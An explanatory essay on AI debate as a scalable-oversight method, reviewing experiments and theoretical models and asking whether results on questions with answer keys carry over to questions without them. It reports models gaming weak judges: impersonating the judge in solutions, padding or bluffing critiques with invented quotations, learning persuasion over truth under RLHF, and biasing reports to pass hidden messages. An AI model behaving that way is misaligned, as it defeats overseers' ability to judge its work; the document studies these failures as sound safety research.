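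Debate helped only when the critic outperformed the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims, so Elasky and colleagues propose testing for both conditions before relying on debate. Without an answer key, a developer could still read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims, but could not tell whether the critic is right more often than the judge. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a general law, and that nobody has shown that the same conditions matter in fuzzier domains.

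In 2026 Kenton and colleagues went further and trained a model through debate, using mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition. The rewards came only from a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% on problems it had not trained on. With an opponent it reached 74.7%, and a comparison model that trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

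(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The researchers considered it more important that debate kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued, while the model without an opponent got worse. That model had learned to add comments to its solutions in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time.

They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

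MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

where *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. A value of 1 means perfect judgment, and 0 means that the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts 74 of those, along with 24 of the 25 incorrect ones. The judge is right 75% of the time, but the MCC is only about 0.08. All four numbers depend on the answer key.

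The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, and the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they acknowledge that a short limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. In the same year, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics and also found that critics misled the judge while the solutions became more accurate.

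Kenton and colleagues thus did not train on the answer key, but they used it to design the training. With the key, they could see that accuracy was collapsing, so they added a word limit. Developers working on questions without a key would notice that the critic was winning almost every debate, but would find it harder to tell whether the critic was exploiting the judge or most of the solutions were wrong.

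### Where the answer keys come from

Every experiment described here has an answer key, including the ones about controversial topics. Carro and colleagues used subjective questions in an earlier study from 2025, but there they could not measure accuracy in the same way. The keys come from several sources:

| Experiment | Questions | Source of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Handwritten digits | Labels in the MNIST collection |
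| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Science-fiction stories | The QuALITY key, on questions that every reader with unlimited time got right |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Nine sets, from reading to images | Labels in existing question sets |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | COVID-19 claims | Experts who checked claims against scientific articles |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Programming and visual puzzles | Test cases and exact target grids |
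| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Competition mathematics | Reference answers |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Scientific and technological developments | The researchers, without a check by experts in each field |

Some researchers also removed questions that were hard to settle. Khan and colleagues kept only questions whose answers readers had rated as unambiguous. Rahman and colleagues kept claims that people could verify with reliable sources and left out those that depended heavily on the date. These filters make sense because mistakes in the answer key would make accuracy hard to interpret, but they exclude many pending questions and questions on which informed people disagree.

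### From questions with a key to questions without one

Khan and colleagues describe their results as encouraging for aligning models with debate when there is no ground truth, although they knew the answer to every question they used. This conclusion depends on an argument that we can set out as follows:

1. On questions with an answer key, debate makes judges more accurate.
2. Nobody in the debate sees the key, so it doesn't affect the debate.
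3. The improvement must therefore come from what the debaters say and show, and from how the judge weighs it.
4. On questions without a key, debaters can offer arguments and evidence that are just as useful, and judges can weigh them just as well.
5. Debate therefore makes judges more accurate on those questions too.

The best argument for testing debate on questions with a hidden answer key is that the judge is in the same position whether or not the key exists. Suppose experimenters write down the answers to 200 questions, then keep a random half hidden from the judge and destroy the rest. They can now measure the judge's accuracy on only 100 questions, but there is no reason to expect the judge to do worse on the others. Similarly, if Kenton and colleagues had lost their reference answers before a training run, the run would have produced the same model, but nobody would have known how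 good it was.

In many debate experiments, the experimenters use the key to choose the answers being debated. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judge always chose between one correct answer and one incorrect one. Without a key, two debaters who disagree about how many people will apply for visas next year may both be wrong, and then the judge will end up with a false answer even after picking the better argument. This is less of a problem when a model proposes its own solution and the judge can reject it, as in the experiments on code and mathematics.

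A more serious problem is that questions without an answer key usually differ from questions whose key is hidden. People can write a key because they have some way to settle the question, such as a text, a calculation or a set of scientific studies, and debaters can often use the same material to persuade the judge. If nobody can settle a question, the debaters may have nothing comparable to show.

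This could make debate look much better than it is. Suppose that judges are right 80% of the time when the debaters can point to decisive evidence, and 50% of the time when they can't. An experimenter who uses only questions with decisive evidence will measure an accuracy of 80%. If only three in ten of the questions that a developer cares about are like this, the judge's accuracy on the developer's questions will be

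0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the 2024 results suggest that debate's benefit depends heavily on whether the debaters have useful evidence that the judge lacks.

The inference is most convincing for hidden answers, where debaters know something and can show part of it. It is weaker for answers that are out of reach, because debaters may have to rely on indirect evidence, which few of these experiments tested. For disputed facts, it is unclear what "more accurate" would mean. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate training carry over to domains where nobody can verify the answers. They expect judges in those domains to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible or flattering.

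### Debaters who learn only to convince

Training debaters on questions with known answers and then using them on other questions creates a further problem. A model that wins debates about mathematics may have learned to find the correct answer and defend it, or it may have learned to say whatever convinces the judge. As long as the judge can catch most mistakes, both strategies will often lead to the same answers, so the developer may not be able to tell which one the model has learned. But the strategies could lead to very different answers once the judge can no longer catch mistakes.

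In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the model went back to solving the problems correctly. This is encouraging because the rewards favoured correct answers even when the prompt did not. But the researchers say this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. That may not be true of a question the model cannot solve.

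Even in mathematics, critics often bluffed and invented quotations from the solutions they were attacking when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. The researchers do not regard dishonest critics as a failure in themselves, because they discard the critic's arguments after training and keep only the model's ability to write solutions. They are therefore content for the critic to attack every solution, even a correct one. This works if real flaws are easier to attack than imaginary ones. If the judge cannot tell the difference, the model has much less reason to avoid real flaws.

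Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found a similar problem in prover–estimator games, a variant of debate in which one agent makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The rewards favour honest play in theory, but in their experiments the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information.

A dispute about RLHF illustrates what can happen when a model cannot find the truth. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF can teach language models to produce convincing but false answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, points out that in the reading task, the model saw extracts so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. Since the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it unsurprisingly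 learned to persuade. The reward hacking disappeared in the one setting that the critics reanalysed with a newer model and some minor corrections. This makes the original study weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. But debaters who cannot determine the answer to their question are in much the same position as a model that cannot see the relevant part of the story.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how developers may train a model on a proxy, an easier task that resembles the one they care about, and hope that its abilities carry over to the harder task. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing tests of honesty and then ask it to design a better test. If they cannot evaluate the new test, they cannot measure whether the training worked. The researchers think the way forward is either to understand generalisation well enough to predict it or to get better at evaluating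 the harder task.

### Two substitute test sets

Most of the research that Bowkis and colleagues recommend requires tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise but have known answers. These requirements seem contradictory, but the researchers suggest two ways to come close to meeting them.

One approach is to use tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. For example, an experienced statistician may see that a study's control group is unsuitable when a newcomer would not. Researchers could have newcomers judge such studies with and without debate, then compare their accuracy using the statisticians' assessments as the answer key. Because the key would rest on expert judgment, the questions could be much less clear-cut than whether a computer program passes its tests.

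This method still covers only tasks that are easy for someone. If researchers leave out every study on which the statisticians disagree, they will again select questions that people can settle. If they keep those studies and use the majority's answer, the key may contain mistakes, and a judge who is right when most experts are wrong will be marked wrong. The method would show whether debate can bring novices closer to expert opinion, but not whether it can correct the experts.

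The other option is completed research that is newer than the model's training data. For example, researchers could give debaters the notes from halfway through a project and have them argue about which explanation of an odd result was correct. The finished project would supply the answer. Nobody had that answer when the notes were written, and the people working on the project had to rely on their judgment. This is closer to the situation in which developers want to use debate.

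Completed projects are not a random sample of research, because those that never reached a clear result are less likely to be included. Published results can also be wrong. Each new generation of models tends to have more recent training data, so researchers have to keep finding newer projects. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with older training data so that more projects can be used, but the results might not apply to stronger models.

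For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models with a weaker judge and using a more powerful AI judge in place of an answer key. This would be much cheaper than hiring experts, could cover almost any subject, and would reveal when a debater was exploiting a mistake that only the weaker judge makes. But if the two judges shared a weakness, a debater could exploit both, and the experiment would count its success as accuracy.

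Researchers could also use completed research to test whether results on questions with an answer key carry over to questions without one. Bowkis and colleagues propose simulated generalisation experiments, in which researchers train models on different proxies and then test them on completed research problems. For debate, this could mean training debaters on mathematics and then measuring the judge's accuracy on completed problems that took judgment to solve. If accuracy fell to chance while the debaters' arguments became more persuasive, developers would have good reason not to trust the same debaters on questions that nobody has answered.

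## What quotations and citations still establish

Suppose Alice argues that a bill will pass by June, and she quotes a newspaper report that its sponsor has secured enough votes. The judge might take this quotation to show four things:

1. The words are in the source: the newspaper printed that sentence.
2. The source is right: the sponsor really has the votes.
3. The point is relevant: support today bears on whether the bill passes by June.
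4. The point supports the conclusion: with this much support, the bill will probably pass.

A verified quotation establishes only that the quoted words appear in the source. A citation without a quotation establishes even less until someone opens the source and finds the passage. The judge has to decide everything else from what the debaters say.

In a debate about a short story, confirming that a quotation is accurate largely establishes that what it says is true. If the story says that the captain sold his ship, then he sold it, because nothing outside the story could show otherwise. Both debaters have read the same few thousand words, so if Alice quotes a sentence out of context, Bob can quote the next one. This is why Michael and colleagues can call their verified extracts "ground-truth evidence".

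A judge who heard only one side could be deceived even when the quotations from the story were genuine. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, yet their judges were less accurate.

### When no source contains the answer

Alice can cite sources to show the judge what the sponsor said, how members voted last year and how often similar bills have passed, but no source can report the result of a vote that hasn't happened. Even if everything she cites is true, two members may still change their minds in May. Her prediction from these facts is her own argument, so software has no source to check it against.

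When a question is about a distant consequence, such as whether an immigration policy will leave residents better off in thirty years, the best sources usually describe something similar that happened elsewhere. Alice may cite a careful study of a country that adopted such a policy in the 1990s, and Bob may cite an equally careful study of another country where the policy went badly. Both studies can be right, so the judge has to decide which country is the better comparison, and neither study is likely to discuss that.

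Debaters rely on conflicting sources even when the question is easier than one whose answer cannot be checked. In the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, pointing to conflicting evidence was the most common tactic. Two AI models that classified the arguments both detected it for 67% of the claims. The judges saw two sets of citations and had to decide which to believe.

Quotations are weakest on questions of value. If Alice quotes a philosopher who thinks that a promise binds even when breaking it would prevent a larger harm, the quotation establishes what the philosopher thought, but the debate is about whether the philosopher was right. A survey showing that most people disagree matters only if the judge believes that popular opinion is some guide to what is right. If the philosopher's passage contains a good argument, the judge can assess the argument directly, and it hardly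 matters who wrote it.

Michael and colleagues expect future debates to use other kinds of evidence, such as program runs in debates about code, links to web pages, or proposed experiments that the judge could carry out. These would let the judge check more than whether a sentence appears in a text. An experiment could test a claim about the physical world, but it could not determine how much weight a promise deserves.

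### Ten true facts

Debaters can also mislead a judge when every source is right and every quotation is relevant. Suppose that ten true facts bear on a yes/no question, and that the judge starts at even odds. Six of the facts each double the odds of yes, and the other four each halve them. The facts are independent, meaning that each changes the odds by the same factor whatever the judge has already heard. A judge who heard all ten would reach odds of

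2⁶ × (1/2)⁴ = 4

or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

Now let each debater quote only three facts. Alice, who argues for yes, quotes three that double the odds. Bob quotes three that halve them. The odds are

2³ × (1/2)³ = 1

so the judge ends at 50%, exactly where they started. Nobody lied, and the judge gave each fact its proper weight. The judge simply never heard that Alice had three more facts and Bob had only one.

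Allowing each debater four quotations changes nothing. With five, Bob runs out first and the judge reaches 67%. The judge reaches 80% only with six. A longer debate therefore helps, partly because an attentive judge can notice that Bob has stopped producing new facts.

The result can be much worse than a draw if the facts differ in strength. Suppose Alice has eight facts that each double the odds of yes, while Bob has three that each divide them by four. All eleven would again give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If each side quotes three, the odds become 8/64, and the judge gives yes a probability of only 11%. Bob's case fits into a short debate more easily than Alice's, even though hers is stronger overall.

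A judge who knows that both debaters chose their best facts would need to know what each side left out to allow for this accurately. Alice and Bob can both say they have plenty more evidence, and verified quotations cannot establish how much unquoted evidence exists. AI judges may be bad at noticing such gaps. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often accept unsupported rumours assembled from true fragments.

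### A model in which every statement is true

The example is a small case of the feature debate, the simplest version of Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model. Because it leaves out lies, it is a good way to study what perfect citation can achieve.

The world is a long list of features, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for some quantity *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1, that depends on these features. Both debaters know the whole list. They give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, then take turns revealing one feature at a time. After *N* rounds, the judge has seen 2*N* features and forms an estimate *f̂*. The first debater's reward is

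*u*₁ = |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|

and the second debater's reward is the negative of this. A debater therefore wins by giving an answer closer to the judge's final estimate than the opponent's answer is.

The judge in this model is unrealistically good in most respects. They know how likely each possible world is and update correctly on each feature they see. But they treat the features as if nobody had selected them.

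Kovařík and Carey prove that the debate favours the truth if *f* depends on no more than *N* features. An honest debater can use its *N* turns to reveal every relevant feature, whatever the opponent does. If *f* depends on even one more feature, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the judge's estimate is 0 when the true answer is 1.

They describe several kinds of question on which this happens. Some are unfair to one side. Suppose a chain holds only if all four of its links are sound, and each link has a 50% chance of being sound. In a three-round debate, the honest debater can show that three links are sound. The opponent spends every turn on something else, and the judge ends up giving the chain a 50% chance of holding, although it would hold.

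Other debates are unstable. Suppose the question is whether a lamp is on, and the lamp has four switches, each of which reverses it. A judge who knows the positions of three switches still can't tell whether the lamp is on. If the judge expects almost every switch to be down, they will feel confident after each turn, then change their mind completely when the next debater reveals a switch that is up.

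A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Alice's remark about the passport does this, because Bob has to use a turn to bring up the expedited service just to get back to where he was. Kovařík and Carey show that some problems can each take the honest debater several turns to resolve. If the debate ends before the honest debater has dealt with them all, the judge keeps the false impression.

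### How much the unheard evidence matters

The ten facts belong to a gentler case in which each feature is independent evidence. Kovařík and Carey measure its strength by its effect on the logarithm of the odds, so that the judge can add facts up. When both sides play their best, the judge's final log-odds are

*p*₀ + Ev↑ − Ev↓

where *p*₀ is the starting value, and Ev↑ and Ev↓ are the combined strengths of the *N* best facts on each side. The error depends on the facts that remain. If *R*↑ and *R*↓ are the strengths of the unheard evidence for yes and for no, the judge's log-odds are too low by

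*R*↑ − *R*↓

With logarithms to base 2, each of the ten facts has a strength of 1. After three quotations each, Alice has 3 left and Bob has 1, so the judge is off by 2, which is the missing factor of 4 in the odds.

If the debaters begin with their strongest facts, a judge who knows the total number can work out how far off the judge's estimate might be. Four of the ten facts remain unheard, and none is stronger than those already quoted. Together they could multiply or divide the odds by at most 16, so the full evidence might justify any probability from 6% to 94%. The judge would then know not to take the 50% seriously. But nobody knows how many facts bear on whether a government will fall next year, so a judge can't calculate this range for that question.

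Kovařík and Carey suggest another warning sign that requires no answer key. If reversing the order of the speakers changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. This check should expose many unstable debates, but it would miss the problem in the ten-facts example, because Alice and Bob would quote the same six facts in either order and the judge would end at 50% both times.

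Debate does better when a few features matter far more than the rest. In one version of the model, each argument reveals a single binary digit of a feature, and the possible influence of each feature is half that of the one before. If these features can change *f* by at most *L* in total, the error after *N* rounds is no more than

*L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For *L* = 1, this is 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/32 after 25. The judge gets close to the truth long before learning everything, because most of what they haven't heard could make little difference.

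### Accurate reports that carry a second message

Even if debaters leave out nothing that affects the verdict, they may also be able to choose, for reasons of their own, among several true arguments that would each win the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater might prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about the cause, which nobody asked them to judge.

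A simpler example is a program that searches a list for any marked entry. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, but the judge has no idea which half. The program samples entries at random until it finds a marked one, then returns it. The answer is always correct, but the location of the returned entry also lets the judge be 75% sure which half has more marked entries. A program with information about which half that was could give a stronger hint by choosing where to search, while still returning only correct entries.

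For their main result, Holland and colleagues use a debate protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024. Debater A claims that a long computation will probably output yes. Some of the computation's steps may require a human judgment. At each of the *T* steps, A reports the probability that the next bit is 1. Debater B can accept the report or challenge it, which stops the debate. After a challenge, the judge samples that one step many times and rules against A if the report is too inaccurate.

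Suppose A also knows the answer to a second question, written as *Q* = 1 or *Q* = −1. At each step, A reports its honest estimate plus Δ*Q*, where Δ is very small, so every report is slightly above or below the honest estimate, depending on *Q*.

Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), the probability that A wins stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. Here *d* reflects how sensitive the computation is to small errors, and is at least 150. Meanwhile, the information about *Q* that becomes available to the judge is at least on the order of

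*h* × min{1, Δ²*T*}

where *h* is the judge's initial uncertainty about *Q*, measured in bits. Up to the maximum, doubling the number of steps doubles this amount, and doubling the bias quadruples it.

The proof assumes that B is honest, that both debaters take enough samples to estimate each step well, and that *Q* is uncertain at the start. The true probability at every step must also lie between 0.01 and 0.99 for the information to build up, because A can lean only slightly either way when a step is nearly certain.

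This result is weaker than the paper's title might suggest, because it doesn't show that the judge reaches a wrong verdict or comes to believe anything false. The information about *Q* is accurate, and a judge might never notice it. The amounts are also small. With *d* at its minimum of 150, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The formula leaves out a constant, so this is only a rough guide, but a debate of a few speeches falls far short of that number.

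The result does show that checking each report and reaching the right verdict does not necessarily control what else the judge learns. Holland and colleagues also define a version in which the debater tries to move the judge's belief about *Q* towards a target the debater chooses, but they prove nothing about it. If debaters can do this in ordinary language, training on verdicts alone would not discourage it.

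Their partial remedy lets B challenge the average error over the last *W* reports as well as the error in a single report. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady bias, so the smallest bias that B can reliably expose shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*, becoming ten times smaller with a window of 100 reports. In their analysis, an honest A with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an A whose bias exceeds the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work and must be able to find out what the honest reports would have been. In a dispute over which true facts to mention about a bridge, there may be no honest selection to compare with.

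### What an opponent can add

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. In a debate, an opponent can supply such evidence.

This works best when a few facts are decisive. For example, an eleventh fact added to the earlier ten might multiply the odds of yes by 50. Bob would not mention it, but Alice would. If she quotes it with two of her other facts, and Bob quotes three of his, the odds are 50 × 4/8 = 25 to 1, or 96%. All eleven facts would give 99.5%, so the judge misses five facts and still ends up close to the right probability.

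The opponent still has to find the decisive fact and use it. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Those debaters were skilled, and they were arguing about a short story. They might improve with practice, but a debater searching everything written about a country's economy has a harder job.

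An opponent helps much less when the evidence consists of many weak facts. Each fact Alice adds uses up a turn, and Bob can answer it with a weak fact of his own. No single omission she points out would change the judge's mind. Expert judgment may often rest on evidence like this. Michael and colleagues warn that someone who has learned a complex pattern from many examples may be unable to justify it briefly, and they mention the intuition of experienced experts as a possible case. An analyst who has followed hundreds of bills may be right that this one is in trouble but unable to show it with a few quotations.

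One remedy is to let debaters make broader claims. Kovařík and Carey think this may be critical to the success of debate, though their feature debate leaves it out. Instead of quoting three facts, Alice could claim that six of the ten favour yes, and Bob would have to accept this or say which of the six he disputes. She could also cite a study that counts how many of 200 similar bills passed, which puts 200 weak facts before the judge at once. This helps if the debaters agree on how to count, but otherwise Bob can accept every figure in the study and still argue that most of the 200 bills were nothing like this one.

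### What citation still rules out

Citation makes it much harder to invent evidence, and AI models that try to persuade people do invent it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o talked to people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. An AI fact-checker rated 22.8% of the model's relevant factual claims as clearly false.

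In a separate experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims fell to 5.9%, and belief rose by only 4.55 points. The rise may have been smaller partly because the model argued less hard for theories it had reason to think were false. The participants also heard no opponent. Still, the difference suggests that a rule against invented evidence can remove much of a persuader's power, even when the judge cannot establish the truth. But belief still rose, and the fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false, which is a reason not to rely on the rule alone.

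Citations also let an opponent trace where the evidence came from. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, Alice cites three newspaper articles, and the judge lets each one double the odds of yes. Bob follows the references and finds that all three articles describe the same study. The judge should have doubled the odds once, to 2 to 1, instead of three times, to 8 to 1. Bob can show this for a forecast as easily as for a question about the past, because he can check the sources without knowing the outcome.

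Value disputes contain factual premises that debaters can check in the same way. Suppose Alice argues that a town should close its library because it is unfair to make everyone pay for something that only 200 residents use. Bob cites the library's annual report, which lists 9,000 borrowers. Unless Alice has reason to doubt the count, she has to give up that argument, although neither has shown how much a town should spend on books. If she then argues that the roof is too expensive to repair, Bob can ask to see the estimate.

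## Narrowing a dispute to one step when that step is a judgment

Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 prime numbers from 1 to 128. The true number is 31, but the judge has no time to go through the whole range and can only add, subtract and test a single number. Irving and colleagues explain how a debate can still expose the mistake. Alice splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. Her counts have to add up to 32, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they carry on until only one number is left:

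| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 32 | 31 |
| 65–128 | 14 | 13 |
| 65–96 | 7 | 6 |
| 81–96 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–96 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–92 | 2 | 1 |
| 91–92 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge tests 91, finds that it is 7 × 13, and rules for Bob. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob would have had no wrong half to point to, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start. Doubling the range adds only one more split. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which nobody could check one by one, needs 100 splits and still ends with a single test.

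### What the method takes for granted

Zoom-in works on this question because three conditions hold:

1. Both debaters accept the decomposition. Nobody disputes that the primes from 1 to 128 are those from 1 to 64 plus those from 65 to 128.
2. A simple rule recombines the parts. The judge only has to add two counts.
3. The judge gets the final claim right. Whether 91 is prime is not a matter of opinion, and the test is quick.

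The comparison with PSPACE extends this idea to many other problems. A computer with limited memory can run for a very long time, but each state of its memory follows from the previous one by a simple rule. Alice says what the memory will contain at the end and halfway through. Bob says which half of the run she got wrong, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step. A judge who can check one step can therefore oversee a computation too long for anyone to follow. Irving and colleagues think that long chains of argument can often be rearranged this way, with one debater stating the conclusion of the first half and the opponent choosing which half to discuss.

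The proof assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues believe that debate needs judges above some threshold of ability, and that above it the main limit is how capable the AI systems are. They don't know whether people are above that threshold.

The judge does not always have to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that ends in a dispute about a "free functor". Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can see that she has contradicted herself. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, since such a judge might miss a hidden flaw, but the judge can at least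 settle the final claim by logic.

A dispute about expert judgment may never reach a claim that the judge can check. Two debaters who disagree about whether a model schemes might narrow their dispute to how much one experiment matters, with Alice saying that its result multiplies the odds by 4 and Bob saying that it multiplies them by 1.1. They could then discuss how closely the model organism resembles the real agent, but the judge would have to decide how close is close enough.

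### When the final claim is a human judgment

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) treats human judgment as an oracle, which answers a certain kind of question in one step without anyone having to specify how. The debaters can predict the oracle's answers because AI models have a lot of information about human opinions, while the judge asks real people.

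In the basic protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, including those that need human judgment. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is. The method is "doubly efficient" because the judge does little work and an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes.

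People often disagree about fuzzy questions, so the paper also has a version, the one Holland and colleagues analysed, in which the oracle picks a random person and reports their answer. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and plans to collect studies, leave out those with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Alice leaves out one study and says that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges this, Alice wins only if the share of sampled people who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

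This version works only if small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the final output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number *K*. If the chance of a "yes" from the oracle changes by at most δ on any question, the chance that the whole computation outputs yes must change by less than *K*δ. Averaging a thousand people's answers satisfies this easily because a few mistakes hardly change the average, but checking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because one mistake reverses the result.

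The number of judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. With *K* = 1, the paper's protocol requires Alice's probability to be within 1/600 of the judge's estimate, and the judge needs about 20 million samples for that estimate. These constants are fine for a proof, but a practical system would have to accept a much rougher check.

The theorem also defines the correct answer as the one the computation gives when the oracle answers its questions, so it guarantees the answer people would have reached by judging every step. Suppose a caffeine study is sound, but three-quarters of people see a flaw in it. Alice wins by reporting 3/4, and the analysis excludes the study. The debate then meets the theorem's guarantee but may still reach a false conclusion about caffeine.

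An oracle that is usually right may not be enough either. Suppose that Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and the judge would get 990 of them right. If Alice tells the truth at every step, Bob wins whenever he can find and choose one of the other ten, even though the judge is 99% accurate. Training would therefore teach Alice to predict the judge's mistakes and repeat them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and they leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

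### Plausible steps and an improbable whole

Halving a computation also depends on each step having only one correct outcome. Suppose Alice simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and says they all came up heads. Bob can't object to any single toss, because a fair coin often lands heads, but the probability of the whole sequence is about 1 in 10³⁰. In their section on stochastic simulation, Irving and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could choose the random outcome of each step to reach whatever ending it wanted.

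Irving and colleagues consider several remedies. The debaters could fix all the random numbers in advance, which makes the simulation deterministic again, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play this game, especially if small changes have large effects. Bob could point to something that chance can't explain, such as the proportion of heads, but they don't think such evidence always exists. He could also present a different run that is just as plausible and ends differently. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a typical run, so they leave the problem open.

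Doubly-efficient debate stops Alice from inventing lucky outcomes, such as a run of heads. She states the probability that the next step is a 1. Each debater then supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The result is random if either debater chose at random. The next step is a 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise. The judge still depends on her probabilities being right.

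In a forecast, those probabilities may be the whole dispute. Suppose the bill will become law by June only if five things happen: a committee approves it, the leadership schedules a vote, the first chamber passes it, the second chamber passes it, and the president signs it in time. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. If Alice gives each a probability of 0.9, the bill's chances are

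0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

and if Bob gives each 0.8, they are

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Alice expects the bill to pass and Bob expects it to fail, though neither has said anything that sounds unreasonable about any one step.

When Alice and Bob disputed the number of primes, narrowing the debate isolated the whole error in one number, 91. The difference between their forecasts is instead spread evenly over the five steps, so narrowing the debate to one step leaves a smaller difference to judge. If they narrow it to the vote in the second chamber, the judge has to decide whether the probability of that step is closer to 0.9 or 0.8. Even if the judge accepts Bob's figure for that vote and keeps Alice's for the other four steps, the bill is still more likely than not to pass, because 0.8 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.52. Bob may therefore be right about all five steps and win the argument about the second chamber, yet lose the dispute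 over the forecast.

Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. This at least commits Alice to 0.9. To tell 0.9 from 0.8 by counting outcomes, the judge would need many similar votes; with 64, the difference would be about twice the standard error. Doubly-efficient debate settles a disputed probability by sampling the step many times, but the second chamber will vote on this bill only once. The judge could ask many people what they expect, but that would only measure opinion about the vote.

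Bob might do better to refuse to argue step by step. If he can show that only 30 of the last 100 bills at this stage became law, the judge has evidence about whether this one will and doesn't need to settle each step. Alice can reply that this bill has more support than most, and they are then arguing about which past bills are comparable. After June, anyone can score the two forecasts against what happened, but the judge has to decide before then.

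### When two pieces of evidence overlap

Even if every step is right, the rule for combining them can be wrong. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and hears about two reports, each of which would multiply the odds of yes by four on its own. If the reports are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If both reports are accurate, Bob has no false sub-claim to challenge, so he has to challenge the multiplication.

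Bob could expose the overlap between the newspaper articles by following their references to the one study they all described. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with overlaps that are harder to see. In their example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor does not scheme, but all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be unsound.

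Treating papers that rely on the same theory as independent can make the judge's estimate far too low. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 10%, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are treated as independent, the probability falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, and that their results don't indicate whether it is wrong. The probability of scheming is then about 2%, because there is a 20% chance that it should have stayed at 10%. The first estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 200, even if every paper reported its experiment correctly.

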